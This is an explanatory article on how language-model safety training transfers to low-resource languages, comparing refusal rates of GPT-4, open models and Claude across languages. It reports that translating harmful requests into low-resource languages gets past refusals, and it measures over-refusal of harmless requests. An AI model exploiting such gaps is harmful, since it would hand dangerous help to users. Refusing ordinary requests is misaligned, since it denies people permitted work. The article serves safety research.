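# Cross-lingual transfer of language model safety training to low-resource languages

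## How models are trained to refuse, and what makes a language low-resource

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Before releasing one, developers usually train it further to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and to avoid harmful text. Most of the examples in this safety training are in English. Whether the model also refuses in other languages depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes behaviour in another. Transfer works well for languages with a great deal of text on the web, but much less well for low-resource languages, which have little digital text even though hundreds of millions of people speak them.

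### From predicting text to refusing

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in that text. The amount of pretraining text in a given language is the model's pretraining coverage of that language. A model that has only been pretrained rarely refuses anything. It continues a text much as similar texts on the web continue.

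Safety training comes after pretraining, and developers often combine several methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of requests and exemplary answers, which teaches the model to follow harmful requests with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, a separate model learns from the rankings to score any answer, and the developer then adjusts the language model towards answers that score high. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline.

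Each method needs examples that someone has to produce in a particular language. To run DPO on refusals in Yoruba, a developer needs harmful requests in Yoruba, each with a good answer and a bad one, and preferably Yoruba speakers to judge which is which. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most methods were designed for English and depended on large annotated datasets that most languages lack.

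*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 models that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and had system reports. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five had reports describing safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Companies may do more than they report, but the published testing can be narrow. The Llama 3 report covers eight languages, six of them high-resource. Others have since adapted the model for Indonesian, which that testing did not include.

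However, a model uses the same weights for all its languages, so training it to refuse an English request can also change its reply to a Thai one. How much the reply changes depends on how similarly the model represents the two requests.

### Layers and hidden states

A model turns each token of a request into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The models in most of these studies have a few dozen layers. Each layer draws on information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector. The vector at a given layer is called the hidden state. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, write it as *h*ₖ(*x*) for a request *x* at layer *k*, and take it at the request's final token. This position is sensible because the model has by then processed the whole request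 and is about to compute the first word of its reply.

Two texts have similar hidden states when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

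Similarity between hidden states matters because the later layers apply the same arithmetic to a vector regardless of which language produced it. If a Swahili translation of an English request produces nearly the same hidden state as the original, the model will tend to treat the two alike, and a refusal learned in English carries over without any Swahili examples. This is only a tendency, because later layers also use information from earlier tokens. If the Swahili request produces a different hidden state, the refusal may not carry over.

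Overall similarity can also mislead. Suppose two hidden states have only two numbers each, (10, 3) and (10, 1), where the first number encodes the topic and the second encodes how harmful the request is. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the second state's harm value is only a third of the first's. Researchers therefore also measure hidden states along a single direction, such as the refusal direction, which is the mean hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones.

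### Counting web pages

Studies of refusal classify languages mostly by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Aziz and colleagues explain that developers seldom publish the language mix of their pretraining data, so researchers have to use the open web as a proxy. A language is high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) already used these cut-offs, with a further "extremely low" tier below 0.01%.

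Aziz and colleagues study 23 languages. The ten high-resource languages are English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The medium-resource languages are Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

In one 2026 crawl, English accounted for 40.58% of pages, Turkish for 1.35%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). English thus had about 62 times as many pages as Arabic, a medium-resource language, and about 400 times as many as a language at the low-resource cut-off would have.

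Common Crawl (2024) counts HTML pages by primary language, using a detector that can identify 160 languages. The world has over 7,000 languages, so most of them cannot appear in the figures. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer. The statistics also count every page equally, regardless of length, while a model is trained on tokens.

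The mix of languages in a model's training data also differs from the mix on the web. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes how the model's developers filtered their non-English web data. They kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents in 20 widely written languages, including Persian and Arabic, and sampled documents in all other languages at random. A language's share of Common Crawl is therefore a rough guide to its pretraining coverage, and Aziz and colleagues themselves call it a coarse proxy.

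Studies can place the same language in different tiers if it is near a cut-off. Bengali counts as low-resource in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests used in many refusal experiments, but *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classifies it as medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl. An average for "low-resource languages" therefore depends partly on which languages the study included in that tier.

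Low-resource languages also vary widely in how much text they have. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) finds about 40 times as much text in Hausa as in Fongbe, though both are low-resource West African languages. *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that web text in low- and medium-resource languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all, and that the clean text often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. A model trained on such sources may learn a language's formal register but get very little exposure to how people ask each other for things.

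### Counting datasets

The other common measure comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which predates most of the work on refusal. The paper placed languages on two axes, one for unlabelled text and one for labelled datasets, in which people have marked each item with the right answer. It measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and counted the labelled datasets in two catalogues, LDC and ELRA. Each dataset counted as one whatever its size, on the reasoning that assembling one takes a certain amount of effort. The languages fell into six groups, numbered 0 to 5.

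| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean |
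| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages counted, and these languages have virtually no unlabelled text to train on. Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web but too few labelled datasets.

The two measures agree at the extremes but disagree in between. Indonesian is in class 3 but makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl. Hindi, which *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) places in class 4, makes up less than 1%. The low-resource tier of Aziz and colleagues includes languages from several classes, such as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba in class 2 and Sinhala in class 0.

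The classes are partly out of date. When Joshi and colleagues drew them up, a leading multilingual model, mBERT, had been trained on Wikipedia, so the number of Wikipedia pages was a natural measure of how much text a language had. Later models were trained on text from the wider web, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes based on how much text each language has in Common Crawl.

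The remaining disagreement between the measures is real, because they track different shortages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that Persian, with 0.7 to 0.9 percent of the measured web, is short of annotation, not simply of text. Safety training depends on annotated examples, and a language can have enough text for a model to learn it well but still have almost no examples of refusals.

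### Why speaker numbers do not settle it

Languages with more speakers don't always have more resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gives examples. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has about 5 million and is in class 3. Tajik, with 8.4 million, is in class 1 along with Bashkir, which has 1.1 million.

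The amount of available text shows the same reversal. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus for training models, has about 1.17 billion words of Belarusian, or 11.5 gigabytes. *AfrIFact* (2026) reports 239 megabytes of Yoruba in another web corpus, MADLAD. The ratio of nearly fifty to one is only rough, because the two corpora filter their pages differently and Cyrillic letters take up more storage than Latin ones. Comparisons within MADLAD are more reliable. Hausa, with 77 million speakers, has 630 megabytes, while Swahili, with 71 to 106 million speakers, has 2,400 megabytes.

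The mismatch between number of speakers and amount of web text also affects widely spoken languages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares languages' shares of Common Crawl pages with their shares of the world's speakers. Japanese has 5.6% of the pages and 1.5% of the speakers, while Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%, so Japanese has more than twenty times as many pages per speaker.

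*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) includes speakers in its definition by dividing a language's share of websites by its share of native speakers. Hindi has 350 million native speakers and 0.04% of websites, so it is low-resource by this ratio, although it is medium-resource by Common Crawl and in the second-best class by datasets. The ratio gives some indication of how fairly the web serves Hindi speakers. But it is a poor predictor of how well a model learns a language, because that depends on the total amount of text, regardless of how many people speak the language.

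None of these measures accounts for similarities between languages. Belarusian is close to Russian, which has some of the most text of any language on the web, and Ivanova notes that Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, though written in a different script. A model may well learn some of its Belarusian from Russian text, which a count of Belarusian pages would miss.

### How English-centred the research is

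Research could test whether safety training done mostly in English works in other languages, but it has also focused on English. Yong and colleagues searched Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024 for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and labelled nearly 300 by hand for topic and language. They discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Work on other languages also grew, but far more slowly.

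English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Languages such as Swahili and Telugu appeared mainly in large multilingual comparisons, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered around 30 languages. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment and on jailbreaking (getting round a model's refusals), the two topics closest to refusal training.

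Every paper on other languages named the language it studied, but 50.6% of the English-only papers never did. A reader of those papers could easily mistake a finding about English for a finding about language models in general.

The survey stops at 2024, and its keyword filter drops papers on toxicity or hate speech whose abstracts don't use the word "safe". It also leaves out the machine-learning conferences, so it misses some of the central work on refusal across languages, including the MultiJail paper, which appeared at ICLR. But Yong and colleagues chose the ACL venues because they believed these were the most linguistically diverse, and if they were right, a wider survey would find English even more dominant.

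### What a refusal in an untrained language requires

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests only when they are in English, and someone sends it one in Sinhala. To refuse, the model has to understand the request and represent it as harmful, which means that its hidden state must differ from those for harmless Sinhala requests in a way that later layers can use. That difference then has to trigger the refusal that the model learned to give to harmful English requests.

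A failure at any of these points can cause the model not to refuse a harmful request. Aziz and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from a model's answers whether it failed to recognise harm or recognised it but failed to act. Failures of understanding are sometimes easier to spot, because the reply is garbled or irrelevant. But many studies report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse, and this rate counts useless replies as well as dangerous ones.

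Different failures may come from different shortages of data. Too little pretraining text in a language would likely damage the model's understanding first, and the language's share of Common Crawl is a rough guide to that risk. It doesn't show whether the model was trained on any refusals in the language. More Sinhala text is the obvious remedy for a model that cannot understand Sinhala, but even a large amount may not help one that already understands the language and recognizes the harm in a request, yet fails to refuse.

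## How refusal differs between languages

Researchers first measured the gap in refusals between low- and high-resource languages on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that harmful English requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues, who built the MultiJail dataset, found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

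### GPT-4 in eighteen languages

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what GPT-4 wrote when it didn't refuse. They sent it the same harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, as classified by the NLLB translation project, and sorted the answers into three groups: harmless, where the model recognises the malicious intent and refuses; harmful, where it engages with the request and produces harmful content; and irrelevant, where the answer is nonsensical or misses the instruction altogether.

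They then calculated two percentages:

- harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful + harmless answers)
- following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

The harmful rate was 0 to 2% in the high-resource languages and 25 to 38% in the low-resource languages. The following rate was 98 to 100% in the high-resource languages and 65 to 82% in the low-resource languages.

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it is higher than the share of all requests that got harmful help. In Hausa, 76% of requests got a relevant answer or a refusal (the following rate), and the other 24% got an irrelevant answer. The harmful rate of 32% applies only to the 76%, so of every 100 requests, about 24 got harmful answers and 52 got refusals. The last three columns of this table give these counts for all nine languages.

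| Language | Harmful rate | Following rate | Harmful answers per 100 requests | Refusals per 100 | Irrelevant answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 32% | 76% | 24 | 52 | 24 |
| Armenian | 26% | 82% | 21 | 61 | 18 |
| Igbo | 38% | 72% | 27 | 45 | 28 |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% | 27 | 52 | 21 |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% | 18 | 47 | 35 |
| Halh Mongolian | 25% | 72% | 18 | 54 | 28 |
| Luo | 28% | 75% | 21 | 54 | 25 |
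| Maori | 32% | 74% | 24 | 50 | 26 |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% | 19 | 53 | 28 |

The choice of measure can change which language looks worse. Kamba has a higher harmful rate than Armenian, but GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Kamba because it so often failed to give a relevant answer.

On average, GPT-4 refused about 52 of every 100 harmful requests in the low-resource languages, answered 22 harmfully and gave irrelevant answers to 26. Slightly more than half of the requests it did not refuse therefore got no usable answer. The paper's introduction gives a harmful rate of 35% for low-resource languages, but the figures for the individual languages average 30%.

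### Three open models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with three small open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They sent each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each answer as a refusal or not. For each language, harmful refusal is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and harmless refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

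On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Most of the decline is between the medium and low tiers. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused first and the percentage of harmless prompts refused second.

| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
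| High-resource average | 85.6 / 0.9 | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 |
| Low-resource average | 28.8 / 13.5 | 70.3 / 10.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
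| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

All three models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, but the size of the drop varies widely. Gemma refuses 70.3% of harmful requests in these languages, while Qwen refuses only 28.8%. Gemma's rate is about the same as Llama's in medium-resource languages. In Swahili, Gemma's rate is within 12 percentage points of its 97.9% in English, so a model of this size can do fairly well in at least one low-resource language.

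The amount of text in a language doesn't predict refusal well within the lowest tier. Swahili has more text and datasets than Sinhala, but Qwen refuses almost twice as many harmful requests in Sinhala. The language with the lowest refusal rate also depends on the model. It is Amharic for Qwen and Llama, but Burmese for Gemma.

### Why harmless requests matter

A model that refused every request would refuse all the harmful ones but be useless, so researchers also need to know how often it refuses harmless requests. A model's selectivity is the percentage of harmful requests it refuses minus the percentage of harmless requests it refuses, in percentage points.

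Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, the highest rate among its low-resource languages. But it also refuses 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is only 3.7 points. In Swahili it refuses far fewer harmful requests, but its selectivity is 13.9 points. Someone using Qwen in Yoruba would therefore have many ordinary requests refused and get very little protection in return.

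The three models refuse an average of 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource tier, compared with about 1% in the high-resource tier. Excluding Yoruba lowers the low-resource average to 6.5%, while the refusal rate for harmful prompts stays at 43.9%.

Average selectivity therefore falls from about 87 points in high-resource languages to about 34 in low-resource ones. The models again differ widely. Gemma's selectivity in Swahili is 85.2 points, about the same as Qwen's average across the ten high-resource languages. Qwen's selectivity in Amharic is slightly below zero because the model refuses harmless requests a little more often than harmful ones.

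### Anthropic's results by language

Much larger commercial models may behave differently. Anthropic publishes some results by language in its system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases and describe its testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives harmless response and over-refusal rates separately for seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gave a harmless response. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that it declined.

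| Language | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |

English had the lowest harmless response rate, so there is no sign of weaker protection in the other six languages on these requests. The model refused slightly more harmless requests in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other four languages, but still only about 1%. Anthropic describes the test as nearly saturated because recent models score so close to 100% that it can hardly distinguish between them. The company also ran a harder version with 140,000 prompts, but only in English.

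Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, combines results for the same seven languages. When developers access the model directly, without Anthropic's instructions for its consumer app, the harmless response rate is 96.34% and over-refusal is 0.09%. With those instructions, the rates are 98.54% and 0.47%. The figures do not reflect further safeguards in Anthropic's products, such as real-time monitoring. Anthropic revises these tests between models, so the lower harmless response rate for Opus 5 does not by itself show that it is less safe than Opus 4.6.

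The seven languages also appear in *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The summary gives an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences between languages.

Four of Anthropic's seven languages are in the high-resource tier and three are in the medium tier, so none is low-resource. A test limited to those two tiers can miss a large gap, as Gemma's results show. Gemma refuses an average of 93.4% of harmful prompts across the seven languages, with a low of 88.3% in Korean, but only 70.3% in the low-resource tier.

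The three open models are a poor guide to whether Claude has the same weakness, because they are far less capable than frontier models and already differ from one another by more than 40 points in low-resource languages. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on Global MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge in 42 languages, including low-resource ones such as Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Good results would suggest that the model understands these languages, but they would not show whether it refuses harmful requests in them.

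### Independent tests in African and Indic languages

In *LSR* (January 2026), Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has around 2 million speakers.

This is weak evidence for a gap of that size. There were only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests. The English requests were blunt, while the others had a cultural framing, so the test can't separate the effect of language from that of framing. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by searching the answers for English phrases. As he acknowledges, this can count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. Some of the apparent gap may therefore be refusals that Gemini wrote in the user's language.

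Faruna argues that models refuse less often in languages with less training data, and says Yoruba has the most online text of the four languages. Other counts differ. For example, the web corpus MADLAD has more than twice as much Hausa as Yoruba, yet Gemini refused less often in Hausa than in Yoruba.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), as summarised by Lemofouet and colleagues, tested models in 12 Indic languages and found that safety weakened steadily as a language's resources decreased. They also found that requiring answers in a fixed format produced more refusals without preventing harmful answers, so a higher refusal count does not always mean a model is safer.

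### Whether translation explains the gap

Most of these tests rely on machine translation, which tends to be worse for languages with less text. A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless or incomprehensible. If the model then answers it, the study may record a failure to refuse even though the translated prompt was no longer a harmful request. Translation errors could in principle explain some of the gap between tiers.

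Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate to add languages to an existing test set, whose makers had used the same tool. To check the translations, they translated the requests back into English and used a model to score how similar in meaning they were to the originals, from 0 to 100. Harmful requests scored 88.1 in Khmer, the lowest of any language, and between 91.8 and 94.5 in the other five low-resource languages.

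The similarity scores don't match the pattern of refusals. Sinhala scored 94.5, above Chinese at 93.6 and Japanese at 93.2, though all three models refused far more harmful requests in Chinese than in Sinhala. Thai scored 90.3, below Amharic at 92.1, but the models refused an average of 82% of harmful requests in Thai and only 29% in Amharic. Translation errors large enough to affect the similarity score can't explain this difference.

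The check could still miss important errors, such as a translation that keeps a request's topic but loses its harmful purpose. That translation might score well because it would share most of its content with the original. As Aziz and colleagues point out, the score also doesn't show whether a translation sounds natural. A Khmer speaker might never phrase a request the way Google Translate does, and the models might respond differently to the speaker's own wording.

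Machine translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the gap between resource tiers, although it may well affect the size of the gap in particular languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues still found a large gap when native speakers translated MultiJail's 315 English requests into nine languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese.

Shen and colleagues used the same machine translation model to translate the requests out of English and GPT-4's answers back into it. A poor translation could make a sensible answer look like nonsense, so some of the irrelevant answers may result from translation errors. This matters most for languages such as Kamba, which had the highest share of irrelevant answers.

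Comparing languages also requires using the same requests in each one. Aziz and colleagues tested their three models on IndoSafety, a set of requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers checked and partly wrote to cover local harms. Qwen refused only 6.0% of the harmful requests, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. Indonesian has plenty of web text, so language alone is unlikely to explain such low rates. Many of the requests concern subtler harms, such as misleading information, which models may refuse less often in any language.

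### How far to trust the judges

Few research teams can read answers in 23 languages, so most rely on another language model to judge the answers. That model may also be weaker in low-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of GPT-4o-mini's judgements, 100 in each low-resource language, half on harmful requests and half on harmless ones. The people agreed with the model on 92.5%. That figure is high partly because most answers weren't refusals. A judge that never found a refusal would have agreed with the human labels 78.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.787, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest in Swahili, at 97%, and lowest in Burmese, at 88%.

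The judge model labeled 146 answers as refusals. People rejected 32 of those labels and found 13 refusals that the model had missed, so true refusal rates in the low-resource languages may be somewhat lower than the published ones. The check covered no high-resource languages, so it can't show whether the model overcounts refusals there as well. The checkers also had a machine translation of each answer beside the original. If they relied on it, translation errors could have misled them too.

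Aziz and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of two models trained to classify the safety of text, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. The most striking disagreement was in Japanese and Korean, which both have plenty of text. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean according to GPT-4o-mini, 65% and 57.5% according to Qwen3Guard, and about 95% in both according to PolyGuard. The model's apparent weakness in these two languages may therefore be partly a judging error, which makes Llama's average for the medium-resource tier less certain.

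Of the six low-resource languages, PolyGuard supports none and Qwen3Guard supports all but Amharic and Yoruba. In the other four, switching the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3Guard raised average refusal of harmful requests by 0.4 points for Qwen, 3.8 for Gemma and 1.0 for Llama, so the gap between tiers remains. The switch affected harmless requests more, raising Qwen's refusal of them by an average of 12 points. That would make Qwen considerably less selective in these languages than GPT-4o-mini's labels suggest.

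### Garbled answers

Aziz and colleagues told their judge to treat garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request. The models' average compliance rate of 56.1% in low-resource languages is therefore an upper limit on how often they gave harmful help. The study did not count useless answers separately, so it does not show how far the true rate falls below 56.1%.

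The same rule makes a low refusal rate on harmless requests hard to interpret, because a model that replied to everything with gibberish would also have one. Aziz and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that the models still answer ordinary requests and fail specifically on harmful ones. But Qwen's refusal rates in Amharic, 4.4% for harmful requests and 5.4% for harmless ones, are what one would expect from a model that could barely use the language.

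Exam scores give this reading only weak support. Qwen answered 26.2% of the Amharic questions in Global MMLU correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. Gemma did even worse, at 23.1%, but refused 72.7% of harmful Amharic requests and only 14.4% of harmless ones, so it evidently understood enough Amharic to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. A poor exam score therefore doesn't establish that a model's answers are useless.

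Studies also count useless answers differently, so their headline figures are hard to compare. In Hausa, GPT-4 gave 52 refusals, 24 harmful answers and 24 irrelevant ones. The rule Aziz and colleagues use would give a compliance rate of 48%, while Shen and colleagues report a harmful rate of 32% for the same answers. Anthropic's measure is based on whether a response facilitated the harm, so an irrelevant answer would presumably count as harmless, giving a harmless response rate of 76%. A developer using that measure could report a fairly high score in a language its model handles very poorly.

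Even a fluent answer may be too wrong or vague to help someone planning harm, and a refusal judge does not check for either. Aziz and colleagues also cut answers off after 128 tokens, which is usually enough to see whether a model is refusing but often too little to tell how much help it would have given.

Irrelevant answers offer little lasting protection, because they depend on the model remaining bad at the language. If GPT-4 had understood Hausa better, its 24 irrelevant answers might have been refusals or harmful answers. If they had split in the same proportions as the relevant answers, about 8 would have been harmful, bringing the harmful total to 32 in every 100 requests.

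## How training on English changes answers in other languages

Because a model uses the same weights for every language, safety training in English can also change its answers in other languages. The change is larger for some texts than for others, and a single layer is enough to show why.

### One training step in one layer

A linear layer multiplies a hidden state *h* by a table of weights *W* to produce an output *z*:

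*z* = *W* *h*

Suppose that *h* comes from a harmful English request, and that the model should refuse the request but currently doesn't. Training first computes an error signal *d*, with one number for each number in *z*. Each number in *d* gives the rate at which the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) would rise if that output increased. The training step then changes the weights by

Δ*W* = −*η* *d* *h*ᵀ

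Here *η* is the step size, and *d* *h*ᵀ is a table in which each entry is one number from *d* times one number from *h*. A weight therefore changes most when both its input and the error in its output are large.

Now take a second text, with hidden state *h*′. The new weights shift its output by

Δ*z*′ = Δ*W* *h*′ = −*η* *d* (*h* · *h*′)

The term in brackets is the dot product, the sum of products in the cosine similarity formula. If it is positive, the second text's output moves in the same direction as the English request's, by an amount proportional to the dot product. If it is zero, training on the English request doesn't change the second text's output, and if it is negative, the model becomes less likely to refuse the second text.

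The formula contains no term for language. The training step affects both a Thai translation of the request and an unrelated English sentence only through their dot products with *h*.

### Overlap in meaning

Suppose that each hidden state consists of a meaning part *m* and a language part *l*, which occupy separate positions in the vector. The dot product then splits into two:

*h* · *h*′ = *m* · *m*′ + *l* · *l*′

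If the two languages also use separate positions for their language parts, *l* · *l*′ is zero and the effect depends entirely on meaning.

The numbers in the table below are made up for illustration. Each hidden state has four numbers, which stand for topic, harm, English and another language. The output is a single refusal score. The step size is chosen so that one training step on the harmful English request raises each request's score by the dot product of its hidden state and that of the harmful English request. The last column gives the total change in score after a second training step, this time on a harmless English request that the model should answer.

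| Request | Hidden state | Change after the harmful example | Change after both examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (2, 2, 1, 0) | +9 | +4 |
| English, harmless | (2, 0, 1, 0) | +5 | 0 |
| Strong-overlap language, harmful | (2, 2, 0, 1) | +8 | +4 |
| Strong-overlap language, harmless | (2, 0, 0, 1) | +4 | 0 |
| Weak-overlap language, harmful | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| Weak-overlap language, harmless | (0.5, 0, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 |
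| Faint-harm language, harmful | (2, 0.25, 0, 1) | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| Faint-harm language, harmless | (2, 0, 0, 1) | +4 | 0 |

After the first step, the increase for the harmful request is 89% of the English increase in the strong-overlap language (8 out of 9) and 22% in the weak-overlap language.

But the first step also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, because they share a topic with the harmful one. The model can refuse selectively only if harmful requests in the new language overlap with the harmful English request more than harmless requests do. In the faint-harm language, the harmful request overlaps only slightly more than the harmless one. It gains 4.5 points, more than twice as much as in the weak-overlap language, but the harmless request gains 4.

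Developers therefore mix ordinary requests and helpful answers into the training data. If the harmless English example produces an equal error in the opposite direction, the total change for any text is

(*h* of the harmful example − *h* of the harmless example) · *h*′

The topic and language numbers cancel, leaving only harm. The difference in brackets is a one-example version of the refusal direction. The strong-overlap language ends up with the same 4-point gap as English, while the faint-harm language ends up with a gap of only half a point. So a model could represent a language's topics almost exactly as it does in English and still learn very little about refusing in that language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English.

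### From one layer to a whole model

A full model has many layers, and a training step can change all of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula for the whole model. It replaces the dot product of two hidden states with a measure of how similarly the model's weights affect its outputs for the two prompts. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, training on one prompt also changes the answer to the other. The formula covers only the first token of an answer, but that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

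Lu and colleagues also connect this measure to hidden states. If the later layers stay fixed and some further assumptions hold, the measure is at most a weighted version of the dot product plus a small remainder. Two prompts with very little overlap therefore can't affect each other much, but this upper limit doesn't guarantee that prompts with a lot of overlap will.

Lu and colleagues found that safety training can make models refuse harmless prompts. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but the training also raised the refusal rate above 20% for harmless prompts that look toxic, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. The measured similarity between toxic prompts and these look-alikes was high throughout training. When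 the researchers first trained the models to give the two kinds of prompt more distinct hidden states, the later safety training caused fewer mistaken refusals.

The experiments used prompts from English datasets, so they don't measure transfer between languages. But they support the point about selectivity, which is that the same overlap can spread refusals to harmless requests as well as new harmful ones.

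The formula also describes only one small training step, while safety training involves many. Overlap could change during training, but some evidence suggests that it changes slowly. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared the whole-model similarity measure before and during fine-tuning and found the two nearly proportional, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends the framework to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, also found the measure fairly stable in a test with handwritten digits. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can move from a linear approximation of this kind. If these results hold for safety training, the overlap between languages after pretraining should be a reasonable guide to which languages the training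 will affect.

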